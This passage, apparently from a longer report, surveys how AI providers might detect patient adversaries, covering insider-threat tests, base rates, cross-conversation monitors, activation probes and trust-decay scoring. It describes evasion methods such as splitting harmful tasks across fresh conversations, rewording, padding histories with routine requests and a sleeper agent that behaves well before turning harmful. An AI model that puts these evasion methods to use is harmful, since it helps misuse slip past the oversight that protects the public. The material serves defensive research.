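Planting test cases in the data is one way to learn what a monitor misses. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a test of this kind. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the results.

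The data came from about 5,500 people at a company the researchers couldn't name. Software on their computers recorded logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing, about 1,000 actions per person per day. The researchers assumed all this real activity was harmless. A separate team, led by CERT, then invented malicious activity based on known insider cases and added it to the records of real employees whose normal work suited the story. In the main story, three colleagues conspired to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival firm. The researchers building the detectors received the answers only after submitting their results.

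In most of the tests, the detectors ranked user-days, each covering everything one person did on one day, from most to least suspicious. In September 2012, the planted activity involved 13 people and covered 98 of roughly 120,000 user-days.

On the October data, one method had a 97.9% chance of ranking a random malicious user-day above a random harmless one. Even so, the user-days at the top of its list, which an analyst would check first, were mostly harmless. The table shows how many of September's 98 malicious user-days each of three methods found.

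| What the method looked for | In the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd combinations of activity, compared with the user's other days | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Unusual use of files and removable drives | 0 | 17 | 54 |
| A ringleader recruiting others to steal files | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The first method found the most, but an analyst would have had to review 5,000 user-days to see the 72 malicious ones. Another 26 malicious user-days were further down the list. If each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take more than 800 hours, which would occupy about five full-time analysts for that month at a company with only 5,500 monitored people.

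The ringleader detector needed far less work to find its first 43 malicious user-days. Its designers hadn't seen the planted scenario, but they had studied real thefts and guessed well. The detector then found almost nothing more, because it excluded 33 malicious user-days that didn't fit the designers' assumptions. Monitoring for a specific plan is efficient if the adversary follows that plan. A detector based on web browsing did slightly worse than chance in September because the planted thieves hardly used the web.

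Counting days makes the methods look somewhat worse than they were, since one suspicious day may be enough to make an analyst review the rest of a user's activity. When the researchers ranked users by their activity over all of October, one method put all six planted insiders in the first 228 places, but another ranked the last of them 2,926th, so an analyst would have needed to know beforehand which ranking to trust.

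The test also supports combining several weak signals. When Senator and colleagues removed 29 measures that seemed uninformative by themselves, the leading method's chance of ranking a malicious day above a harmless one fell from 97.0% to 79.3%. An AI provider that monitored only for the most obvious signals might lose accuracy in the same way.

Senator and colleagues wrote that their system was not ready for deployment. In a follow-up, *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues examined eight months of real activity and found many kinds of planted insider without knowing in advance what to look for. Patient adversaries would still be harder to find than the September thieves, who averaged seven or eight active days each. Someone who wants one answer from an AI system may give a monitor only one conversation to detect, on a subject they have discussed for months.

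### The colleagues who noticed Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, could be noticed without software. He had held a Top Secret clearance since 2021, and from early 2022 he shared classified information with people he knew on Discord, an online chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

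The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting by October 2021, so Teixeira was presumably among them. This vetting looks for events such as debts and arrests, but posting secrets to a chat group doesn't create a debt and can lead to an arrest only after someone discovers it.

People in his unit noticed more warning signs than the databases recorded. In September 2022 someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his superiors told him to stop. The next month they told him to stop digging into intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. In January 2023 a colleague caught him reading such material again, and he kept his access after all three incidents.

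The Air Force Inspector General's report, released in December 2023, found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks. But some members of the unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The Inspector General concluded that if any of them had reported everything they knew, officials would probably have restricted his access and ended the leaks several months sooner. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

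The investigation also found wider failures. Nobody had given the unit the results of his background investigation, supervision of the night shift was weak, and people confused having access to a system with needing to know what was on it. An AI provider could make that last mistake by treating a vetted customer's approval for one kind of work as a reason to answer anything.

The leaks had been going on for months by September 2022, so a better response then, even an immediate suspension, would only have cut them short. That would still have helped a lot. Tips expose more workplace fraud than any other source, and people may be more willing to send them if they expect a measured response. Similarly, if reviewers at an AI company can only ban a user or do nothing, they will probably do nothing in many ambiguous cases.

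### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Teixeira's colleagues only had to worry about one person, which is easier than screening everyone. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of lie-detector tests for government employees, illustrates the difficulty with a well-known example in which 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a fairly accurate polygraph test. The examiners can choose how much evidence of deception counts as failing.

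| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Harmless employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare most harmless employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The second fails far fewer harmless employees, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and may then look more trustworthy than before, as Montes did after passing her polygraph. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

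### 100 adversaries among 10 million accounts

AI companies have many more users than a laboratory has employees, and adversaries may be much rarer among them. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to adversaries, and its detector flags 80% of adversaries and 1% of harmless accounts. It will flag 80 adversaries and 99,999 harmless accounts, so only about one in 1,250 flagged accounts will belong to an adversary.

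The monitor flags 80% of hostile accounts and 1% of innocent ones, so by Bayes' rule a flag multiplies the odds that an account is hostile by 80. Those odds were only 1 to 99,999 before the flag, so nearly every flagged user is innocent.

One remedy is to run a second, independent check on the flagged accounts. If it recognises 90% of the adversaries and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless users, 72 adversaries and about 1,000 harmless accounts remain flagged. Another remedy is to monitor only a trusted tier, whose members get the most dangerous help. If the tier has 20,000 accounts and 20 of them are adversaries, the original detector flags 16 adversaries and about 200 harmless accounts. The provider could also combine the two. The last column below assumes that someone spends ten minutes on each account still flagged.

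| What the provider monitors | Adversaries flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts, one check | 80 | About 100,000 | 0.08% | 16,700 hours |
| All accounts, two checks | 72 | About 1,000 | 6.7% | 179 hours |
| Trusted tier, one check | 16 | About 200 | 7.4% | 36 hours |
| Trusted tier, two checks | 14 | About 2 | 88% | Under 3 hours |

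These rates are invented, and the results depend on several assumptions that a real provider might not be able to meet.

The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If the detector flags honest security workers because they write about malware, a second model reading the same messages may flag them for the same reason. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless users who reach it instead of 1%, the provider would have about 30,000 false flags left instead of 1,000. Asking an employer to confirm a project would be more independent than rereading the conversation, but nobody could do that for 100,000 accounts. Unless the provider monitors only a small tier, it also needs a second check that takes little work per account.

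The 80% detection rate has to hold for patient adversaries specifically, because a detector could reach 80% overall by catching nearly all the impulsive abusers and hardly any of the patient ones. If it caught only 10% of the adversaries in the trusted tier, it would flag 2 of them along with the same 200 harmless members.

Monitoring the tier works this well only because the example assumes that one account in 1,000 there is hostile, compared with one in 100,000 overall. This could be realistic, since people who want dangerous help have a reason to seek wider access. But if vetting made hostile accounts as rare in the tier as in the rest of the service, the tier would probably contain none, and the detector would still flag about 200 honest members. The 80 adversaries outside the tier also go unmonitored, which is acceptable only if the help available to ordinary accounts can't do much damage.

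The 1% false-positive rate applies to a single check of a whole account. If the provider repeated the check every month and the check's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 11% of harmless users at least once in a year, or more than 1.1 million people. A detector that judges single messages needs to be far more accurate. The security worker in the opening example sent about 1,300 messages in six months. To keep the chance of wrongly flagging that account at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 130,000, again assuming independent errors.

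The number of adversaries is also a guess, and a provider would struggle to check it. If one account in 100,000 is hostile, a team that examined 10,000 randomly chosen accounts without error would have about a 90% chance of finding no adversaries. In a tier where one account in 1,000 is hostile, the same team could expect to find ten.

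## Detecting misuse across an account's whole history

The number of adversaries a detector catches depends heavily on how much of an account's history it can access. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested several stateful monitors, which combine evidence from a user's separate conversations. Most are designed to catch an adversary who gathers harmful assistance piece by piece, and they are much less useful against one who behaves harmlessly until making a single harmful request.

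### What the monitor receives, stores and decides

A stateful monitor needs an identifier, usually the account, to link conversations. It receives the user's messages, the model's answers and sometimes the results of software tools that the model ran. It may store the whole record, a selection of messages or a short list of facts. When a new request arrives, the monitor applies a rule to the stored information or gives it to a language model to assess. The provider can then block the request, restrict the account or ask a person to review the case.

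A monitor that judges each conversation alone stores nothing between conversations. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this helps an attacker by giving nine models two harmful tasks, one of them phishing, in 1,080 runs. They counted an attempt as successful if the answers together made up at least half of the harmful whole. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when all parts of the task came in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh conversation. Some models resisted, and splitting the task made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4.

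A detector given only one conversation can miss an attack spread across several, just as the model can. When Isak and Dressman ran a detector on each conversation separately, 96.2% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks.

### Keeping the most suspicious messages

Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps a selection of each user's messages. Their simulated harmful users sent parts of biology questions that safety-trained models refuse, while the harmless users sent parts of biology questions that models answer. Both groups asked about biology, which is realistic for dual-use subjects and makes them hard to tell apart.

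The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An existing safety classifier that judged one message at a time had an AUC of 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. The trained version reached 0.89 on messages meant to trick a model into answering openly harmful questions, so splitting made detection harder even for a detector trained on such split-up questions.

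The simplest way to add history is to show the detector a user's latest messages. This fails if the harmful ones are further back. The security account in the opening example sent about ten messages per working day, so its latest 30 would cover only three days.

Brown and colleagues' buffer keeps the 30 messages with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are. Whenever the user sends a new request, a language model reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or harmless. Ordinary questions can't push a suspicious message out, because they score lower. The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained classifier. This suggests that the judge must be good at connecting messages to one another.

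An AUC of 0.86 still leaves many errors at any threshold a provider might choose. When Brown and colleagues set the buffer to catch 90% of the harmful cases, between 13% and 19% of its flags were correct. (Their table calls the other 81% to 87% a false-positive rate, but these figures are the share of flags that were wrong.) Judging messages separately was much worse, with only 1.5% of flags correct if one prompt in 100 was harmful. But mixing in harmless messages could still increase the number of false flags for every classifier they tried.

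Such a buffer may also treat long-standing users unfairly. Suppose 2% of an honest security worker's messages look suspicious out of context. The buffer would hold 2 of them after 100 messages and 26 after 1,300, close to its limit of 30. The judge would then see many alarming requests from someone whose conduct had never changed. The simulated users had sent at most 400 messages, so the tests provide little evidence about accounts that are years old. An operator could tell the judge how many messages the user had sent in total, but an adversary could then look better by sending more harmless ones.

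### Counting components instead of suspicion

Magnet, the monitor that Isak and Dressman propose, tracks which components of an attack the assistant has given a user, rather than scoring suspicion. Experts first break each kind of attack into the components it requires. After each conversation, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they supplied. The monitor then combines the marks from all the user's conversations with a logical OR, so a component counts as supplied if it was marked in any conversation.

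It is easiest to follow with a harmless goal. Suppose a decorated cake has four components, and a user has had four conversations:

| Conversation | Sponge recipe | Icing recipe | Oven settings | Decorating guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for a sponge recipe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Asks for a poem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Asks about icing and ovens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Asks for the sponge recipe again | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
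| **Account total (OR)** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

The account has three of the four components. With a threshold of three-quarters, the monitor would now flag it. Another hundred poems would reduce the share of conversations about cake from 75% to under 3%, but the total would stay at three out of four because harmless conversations add zero. In Hu and colleagues' trust score, by contrast, harmless messages can outweigh harmful ones.

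Magnet also ignores what users say about themselves. Isak and Dressman argue that anyone can give a request an innocent purpose, but that what the assistant produced is harder to disguise. A professional persona that took six months to build would therefore not affect this monitor, though it might still affect the model that answers.

They compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were right, recall is the share of attacks caught, and F1 is an average of the two that is low if either is low. Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1.

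| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each conversation separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from looking across conversations. Magnet's recall is three points higher than the 20-message detector's, or about five more attacks caught if half the scenarios were attacks. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers repeated the messages from one conversation 25 times to crowd out the rest. The 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. In principle, repetition shouldn't change a Magnet total, so the model that marks the components is probably somewhat inconsistent.

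The harmless scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks. About half of all the scenarios were attacks, so a precision of 95% wouldn't hold on a service where adversaries are rare and false flags far outnumber correct ones.

The bigger worry is that Magnet also keeps its records of honest users permanently. Suppose an attack needs five components, all of which web developers sometimes ask for, and an honest developer has a 10% chance each month of obtaining each one. After six months, about 2% of such developers would have all five. After two years, 66% would. Their accounts would look the same as those of adversaries who had collected the components on purpose. Letting old marks expire would help these developers, but it would also help an adversary who worked slowly enough.

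### When a longer history hides the harm

Current models can read very long texts, so a provider could also give one an account's whole history and ask whether it looks harmful. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench, which contains 26 attacks spread over many conversations and 28 harmless histories, half of which were designed to resemble attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each history in three ways: by reading the conversations one by one, by reading the full log, and by reading a buffer of 50 messages that a separate program had selected as the most unusual.

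Azarafrooz then made the test harder by having a second model reword the conversations that looked harmful on their own so that they read like authorised work. The model kept the concrete details that connected them.

| What the model read | Attacks caught, original wording (of 26) | Attacks caught after rewording (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary histories (of 14) | False alarms, attack-like histories (of 14) |
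|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The model caught the fewest attacks when it read the full log, even though the log contained everything the other two methods used. The longest log filled about 15% of the model's context window, so every log fit. In six of the reworded attacks, at least one conversation still looked harmful by itself, but the model didn't flag the full log. Azarafrooz's explanation is that the many routine conversations around the harmful one made it look like noise.

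A long run of routine work in an account's history weakens the monitor, much as remembered conversations make an assistant refuse less. This should worry anyone defending against patient adversaries, because they produce such histories. Providers should therefore be cautious about showing a judge the whole record and asking for one overall verdict.

A sensible precaution is to run a check that uses the account's history alongside one that doesn't. Of the 26 reworded attacks, 19 were caught by the separate readings, the full log, or both, and adding the 50-message buffer raised the total to 21. Combining checks also produces more false alarms, because the separate readings alone flagged 9 of the 14 harmless histories that resembled attacks.

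Azarafrooz acknowledges that these numbers are small enough for chance to explain many of the differences. One company's model did all the judging, with untuned prompts. The attack histories contained only 22 to 40 messages, counting both sides, so the test doesn't show how much worse the problem gets in a history of 1,300.

### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor also has to catch misuse in time. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark of about 6,200 AI agent transcripts to measure this timing. In each harmful transcript, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal. A monitor scored only if its first flag fell within that stretch.

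Several of the 17 monitor configurations separated harmful from harmless transcripts well, with AUCs of about 0.95 on split-up tasks. Their timing was much worse. The best one placed its first flag in the right stretch in only half the harmful transcripts. Nearly all the misses were too early, many of them on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

An early flag is a serious problem if it stops an agent in the middle of honest work. It is less serious if the provider responds by watching the account more closely, because the last components of the attack are still to come. A monitor that reviews conversations in overnight batches would often be too late to stop an adversary who needs only one more answer. The benchmark can't measure how well monitors time their flags over an account's life, because its transcripts are single conversations.

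Pramod and colleagues also tested transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. On most models, the monitors that focused on the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on their purpose, since a refused request gives the user no help but is some evidence of what they wanted. An account record could list the help a user received separately from the requests the model refused. Magnet covers only the help received, because it looks at what the assistant produced.

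### A harmless record and one decisive request

If an adversary only builds trust before making the harmful request, the earlier conversations give these monitors no evidence of misuse to combine. The buffer would hold the 30 oddest messages from a harmless history. Magnet's total would stay at or near zero until the harmful answer, and if that answer supplied everything the adversary needed, a monitor that judged only the latest conversation would have the same evidence.

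Detection then depends on the request itself and on how far it departs from the user's earlier use. The most detailed recent results on detecting misuse from the request itself come from the AI company Reflection AI. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each word or part of a word. The model has already computed these numbers, so the monitor adds little computation. In one test, the monitor ran on an extra processor and slowed the service's output by 0.6%.

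The researchers divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. They set the activation monitor to flag at most 5% of the harmless transcripts in a calibration set. On new transcripts, it caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of the harmless transcripts. A general-purpose language model that read the text caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks at the same setting. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the activation monitor flagged 0.56%, so most programmers would rarely notice it.

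The monitor retains nothing between conversations, so it can't detect a user who slowly assembles harmful assistance across several of them. This is partly an advantage when the user makes the harmful request they were building trust for, because six months of good behaviour can't affect how the monitor assesses it.

The monitor did less well on isolated requests, which are closest to what a patient adversary would send. Alfano and colleagues tested it on 1,000 harmful security requests and 750 harmless ones chosen because models tend to refuse them by mistake. It caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones. It would probably catch fewer requests from a careful adversary, who can word them as a professional would.

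The remaining signal is a change from the user's earlier behavior. A monitor could compare a new request with the user's usual subjects, the danger of their past requests, and their devices and working hours. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on AI accounts. The closest evidence is the insider test on a real company's records, which compared each employee's days with one another. It found most of the planted activity, but only far down a list of mostly harmless days.

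A departure from an account's earlier use could still be useful when combined with a suspicious request. Suppose one in 1,000 sensitive requests in a trusted tier comes from an adversary. At the rates Alfano and colleagues measured, a flag multiplies the odds that a request is hostile by about 14, which brings the chance to 1.4%. Suppose also that 40% of adversaries depart sharply from their earlier use when they make such a request, compared with 2% of honest users. If the two signals are independent, a flagged request that is also a sharp departure has a 22% chance of being hostile, which is high enough to justify asking the user some questions.

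By the same arithmetic, a flagged request that fits the user's history has only a 0.8% chance of being hostile. An infiltrator who has discussed network security since the first day is trying to make a harmful request fit in this way. Providers could respond by raising suspicion when a request departs from the user's history but never lowering it when a request fits. This would inconvenience honest specialists somewhat, so it probably makes sense only for the most dangerous subjects.

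### Several accounts, several providers and unlisted attacks

Monitoring one account's history doesn't cover what the same person does from other accounts. Isak and Dressman tested attackers who used only one user ID, and they suggest linking accounts through identifiers that are harder to multiply, such as payment methods, devices and network addresses. Brown and colleagues point out that opening and rotating accounts takes money and effort, and may itself look unusual. They suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to get.

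Another approach, described in *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), is to look for related requests across all of a service's traffic without knowing who sent them. The system learns to recognise parts of the same harmful goal even when they have little wording in common. It detected more than 76% of goals it hadn't seen in training, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. That is impressive for a system with no account information, though 0.2% of a million harmless requests would still be 2,000 false flags. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, is more pessimistic. It concludes that the requests alone aren't enough against a persistent attacker whose accounts a provider can't link, and that defences also need something like reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account.

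Patient adversaries are less free to spread their requests across accounts, since the trust they build is tied to one account. If a provider gives the most sensitive help only to trusted accounts, the most informative requests will tend to come from a few accounts. This is one of the few ways tiered access makes monitoring easier.

Attackers who use several providers are harder to counter. An attacker could get some components from one company and some from another, then put them together with an open-weight model on a private computer. No company would see all the components or how they were put together. Companies could share their records of suspicious users, but they would have to agree on what counts as suspicious, and an honest user wrongly flagged by one company could then be shut out of all of them.

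Magnet can also find only the attacks that experts have already broken into components. Isak and Dressman compare it to antivirus software that precisely detects the threats on its list but misses all others. Brown and colleagues' buffer needs no list of components, but the classifier that fills it was trained on examples of the same attack it was tested against. The method also relies on harmful parts looking at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary questions. An adversary with a new plan made up of ordinary parts could get past both systems.

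Long-term memory complicates detection further because an assistant's conversations are no longer independent. Isak and Dressman left memory out of their tests, but they note that it could give a provider a convenient place to look for accumulated components. They also note that memory adds risk once someone has compromised it.

### What long records cost in privacy

A monitor can only combine evidence that the provider has kept. Records that might expose a patient adversary in the seventh month would also hold six months of other users' conversations, which can include details about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false flags as an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

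The designs differ in how much data they need to keep. A full log keeps everything, while a buffer keeps only 30 or 50 messages per user. But those are the messages that look worst out of context, so a thief or a hostile government might find the buffer more useful than the log. Magnet needs only a row of ones and zeros for each kind of attack, and the provider could delete the conversations after marking them.

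Deleting the conversations would protect privacy but make mistakes harder to correct. If the only record is a mark showing that the user obtained part of a phishing kit in March, a reviewer can't check whether the model misread a request for an ordinary login page, and the user can't explain the request. One compromise is to keep the short passage behind each mark and delete everything else. Most users would then have almost nothing on file, but a web developer or a virologist might have a great deal because their legitimate work can resemble misuse.

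Short retention periods limit all of these methods. Under a 30-day limit like Anthropic's default for its Mythos models, an adversary could wait for the messages containing one component to be deleted before asking for the next. A running total like Magnet's could be kept after the messages are deleted, which makes it the most practical of these designs for a provider that deletes conversations quickly. Users should know that deleting a conversation would then no longer remove everything the provider had learned from it.

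Data access rights create a smaller problem. Users in many countries can request the personal data a company holds on them, much as Ana Montes requested her own security file. Unless security records are exempt, an adversary could request them to learn how suspicious the account looks before deciding whether to ask for harmful assistance.

Monitoring accounts over their whole history reduces every monitored user's privacy but catches very few people misusing the system. This is a reason to keep long records only where the assistant offers help dangerous enough to need them, such as in a trusted tier whose members have agreed to the record-keeping. A provider has little reason to keep years of records on someone who uses an assistant for recipes and school essays.

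## Trust decay, limits and re-verification compared

A provider that keeps only short records, or finds nothing in long ones, can still decide how much to trust a user with a clean record. The usual proposal is trust decay, which makes past good behaviour count for less over time. Decay works well on abandoned accounts, but it does little against a user who keeps sending harmless messages. Most of the protection therefore has to come from limiting what trusted users can access and re-verifying users when they make a dangerous request.

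### Fading credit

Exponential decay keeps a fixed share of past credit at each step. Suppose a step is one working day, each harmless message earns one credit, and the system keeps 90% of the old credits overnight. A user who sends one message a day has 1 credit on the first day, 1.9 on the second and 2.71 on the third. Growth stops at 10 credits, where the overnight loss of 10% equals the day's new credit. Someone who sends m messages a day levels off at

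m / (1 − 0.9) = 10m

With 10 credits, the plain score from earlier, (a + 1)/(a + 2), is 11/12, or 0.917. This user will never reach a threshold of 0.95. But a user who sends two messages a day levels off at 20 credits and a score of 0.955, so sending more messages is enough to pass the threshold despite the decay.

| Harmless messages a day | Credits when growth stops | Highest score | Days to reach 0.95 | Messages sent by then |
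|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.917 | Never | – |
| 2 | 20 | 0.955 | 22 | 44 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.981 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.990 | 2 | 20 |

Without decay, the same threshold took 18 messages. The security account in the opening example sends ten messages a day, so with decay it needs only two more. Decay instead shuts out the specialist who asks one careful question a day. Faster decay doesn't help much, because even if the system removed half the total every night, an account sending ten messages a day would still level off at 20 credits.

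If an operator counts active days instead of messages, users can't build trust faster by sending more messages. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent limit for AI agents that negotiate repeatedly while one of them secretly tries to prevent a deal. After each negotiation, the agents count good and bad observations of every partner, and the system scales the counts so that one negotiation adds at most one unit of evidence. The system keeps 90% of the old evidence each time, so the total stays below 10 and trust stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

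Sarker and colleagues found that agents with trust scores could identify the saboteur within a few negotiations. But this saboteur tried to prevent a deal from the start, so the test can't show how well trust scores would work against a saboteur who cooperates for months first.

If an AI provider allowed one credit a day, nobody could score above 0.917, so the provider would have to set its threshold below that. A threshold of 0.90 takes 16 active days to reach, which is no obstacle to someone prepared to wait six months. The threshold is more of a nuisance for honest people. If the decay continues through the ten working days of a two-week holiday, a professional who left with 0.917 comes back to 0.818 and needs another 12 working days to regain 0.90. A patient adversary can avoid this by staying active or by having a program send a question each day.

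Decay does reduce the value of unused accounts. The reputation score of an account with 100 credits falls from 0.990 to 0.840 after 30 idle working days, so a thief who finds an account abandoned six weeks ago gets only the lower score.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses decay for a different purpose. It scores skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and halves a skill's trust score about every 69 days if nobody updates it. An update resets the score, but only after the system re-evaluates the skill with current data. This model seems to suit a user's credentials better than their conduct. A year-old check of someone's employer is less reliable than a new one, and the remedy is to repeat the check, since no amount of harmless conversation can replace it.

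### Keeping evidence of harm for longer

Decay also shrinks the penalty for past offences. Suppose a user with 10 credits commits an offence with a weight of 5. The score falls from 11/12 to 11/17, or 0.647. If offences fade as fast as credit and the user continues to send one harmless message a day, the penalty shrinks to 1.74 after ten days and the score rises to 0.80. The table compares this rule with others for the same user and behaviour.

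| Rule | Score after 10 clean days | Score after 50 clean days | Clean days to regain 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 0.778 | 0.910 | 13 |
| Credit and offences both lose 10% a day | 0.800 | 0.915 | 10 |
| Credit loses 10% a day, offences 1% | 0.666 | 0.732 | 105 |
| Credit loses 10% a day, offences never fade | 0.647 | 0.647 | Never at this pace |

For this user, letting everything fade at the same rate is slightly more lenient than letting nothing fade. An operator who adds decay to make a system stricter could make it more lenient instead.

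Keeping offences on record permanently doesn't fully prevent users from regaining trust by sending more messages, since this user could return to 0.80 with a little over 2.3 a day. It does keep the security account below 0.95, but only just. At ten messages a day, the account would level off at 0.944 after one such offence, whereas if offences faded as fast as credit, it would be back above 0.95 in two days.

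Older work on trust between machines supports making trust slow to recover after bad behaviour. *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) describes a simulated device that did five tasks well and then gave dishonest feedback. Its trust had risen to 0.82 before the attack and was back at 0.80 after four more tasks. When the researchers added decay and a "circuit breaker" that the bad behaviour triggered, trust recovered much more slowly. Because they added both at once, the result doesn't show how much the decay contributed.

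*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) states that a system resists on-off attacks if trust falls further after a number of bad actions than it rises after the same number of good ones. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) likewise argues that only a long period of honest behaviour should restore trust. But the 2014 condition compares equal numbers of good and bad actions, so it is of little use for judging resistance to a patient adversary, who may perform 1,300 good actions and one bad one.

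*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system for teams of AI agents, is one of the harshest recent designs. It multiplies the weight of harmful actions, lets neither good nor bad evidence fade, and isolates any agent whose trust falls below 0.3. It blocked more than 86% of malicious behaviour in tests with about five ordinary tasks for each malicious one.

A much longer record would weaken this rule. Under the formula Li and colleagues use, one offence with a penalty multiplier of 100 would lower the score of an agent with 1,300 harmless actions only to about 0.93. The multiplier would have to exceed 3,000 to isolate that agent after one offence. If decay and a daily limit held the credit at 10, a multiplier of 25 would be enough. Decay is therefore more useful for increasing the effect of an offence than for making trust hard to earn. Neither effect stops the first harmful request,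 because the system still judges that request by the agent's earlier score.

Heavier and longer penalties do more harm to honest users who are penalized by mistake. A security worker could lose access for years because a detector wrongly flagged them once. Long penalties are reasonable only when a person has confirmed the misuse and the user can appeal.

### When a long record dampens new evidence

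Some designs make the opposite error and let accumulated history weaken every new signal. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory system for software agents that blocks an agent from writing or deleting memories when its trust falls below 0.3. Every agent starts at 1.0, and each signal changes its trust by

signal × 1 / (1 + 0.01n)

where n is the number of signals already on the agent's record. Flagged content is a signal of −0.03. For a new agent, the first flag costs 0.03. For one with 1,000 earlier signals, it costs 0.0027.

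A new agent therefore falls below the cutoff on its 27th flag, since 26 flags leave its trust at 0.304. An agent that has reached 1,000 signals with its trust still at 1.0 needs 289 flags to fall below the cutoff. These illustrative figures are calculated from the published formula, not measured, and they assume that good signals can't raise trust above 1.

The damping is meant to keep one mistake from ruining an agent with a long good record, but a patient adversary would build exactly that kind of record. Bhardwaj also tested a "sleeper" that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to insert contradictory content. Its trust ended at 0.249, below the cutoff, but this test used a different formula, without the damping. The sleeper also carried out 100 harmful operations, whereas an adversary who needs only one answer would stop after getting it.

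A trust rule can also fail because the software never applies it. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) withdraws an earlier claim that the system forgot memories at a rate that depended on trust. The code ran for every stored fact, but it checked for a column missing from the table it was reading, so trust never affected the result and no error appeared. A provider could catch this kind of fault by feeding a known bad record through the live system and checking that access changes.

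### What newcomers pay

Decay towards zero penalises inactivity as if it were bad behaviour. *ReputationChain* (Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reputation system for companies in a supply chain in which an inactive participant's score drifts towards a neutral 0.5. The drift is slower for participants with more verified transactions. In simulations, honest newcomers made transactions about once every three days. The system wrongly put 36.3% of them below its trust threshold when the decay rate was fixed, and 16.8% when the rate depended on transaction volume.

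The rule that helps newcomers protects participants with long records even more. Under the published formula and settings, the gap between a score and 0.5 halves in about 7 days for a participant with no transactions, 215 days for one with 100, and more than seven years for one with 1,300. Iftekhar and colleagues did not test on-off attacks, so the fairness result is not evidence that the system would withstand an attacker who builds trust first.

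Drift towards a neutral score also helps accounts with bad records, since a score of 0.1 rises to 0.3 in a single half-life with no activity. New transactions can repair a score even faster. Bad outcomes always count at full strength, but each new event replaces 35% of the score. A participant at 0.90 who fails a transaction of average risk drops to 0.62, below the threshold of 0.65, and one success can bring the score back to 0.72.

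Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, are stricter with short records. For high-stakes decisions, their system replaces an agent's success rate with a cautious lower estimate, which for a perfect record of n outcomes is about

n / (n + 3.84)

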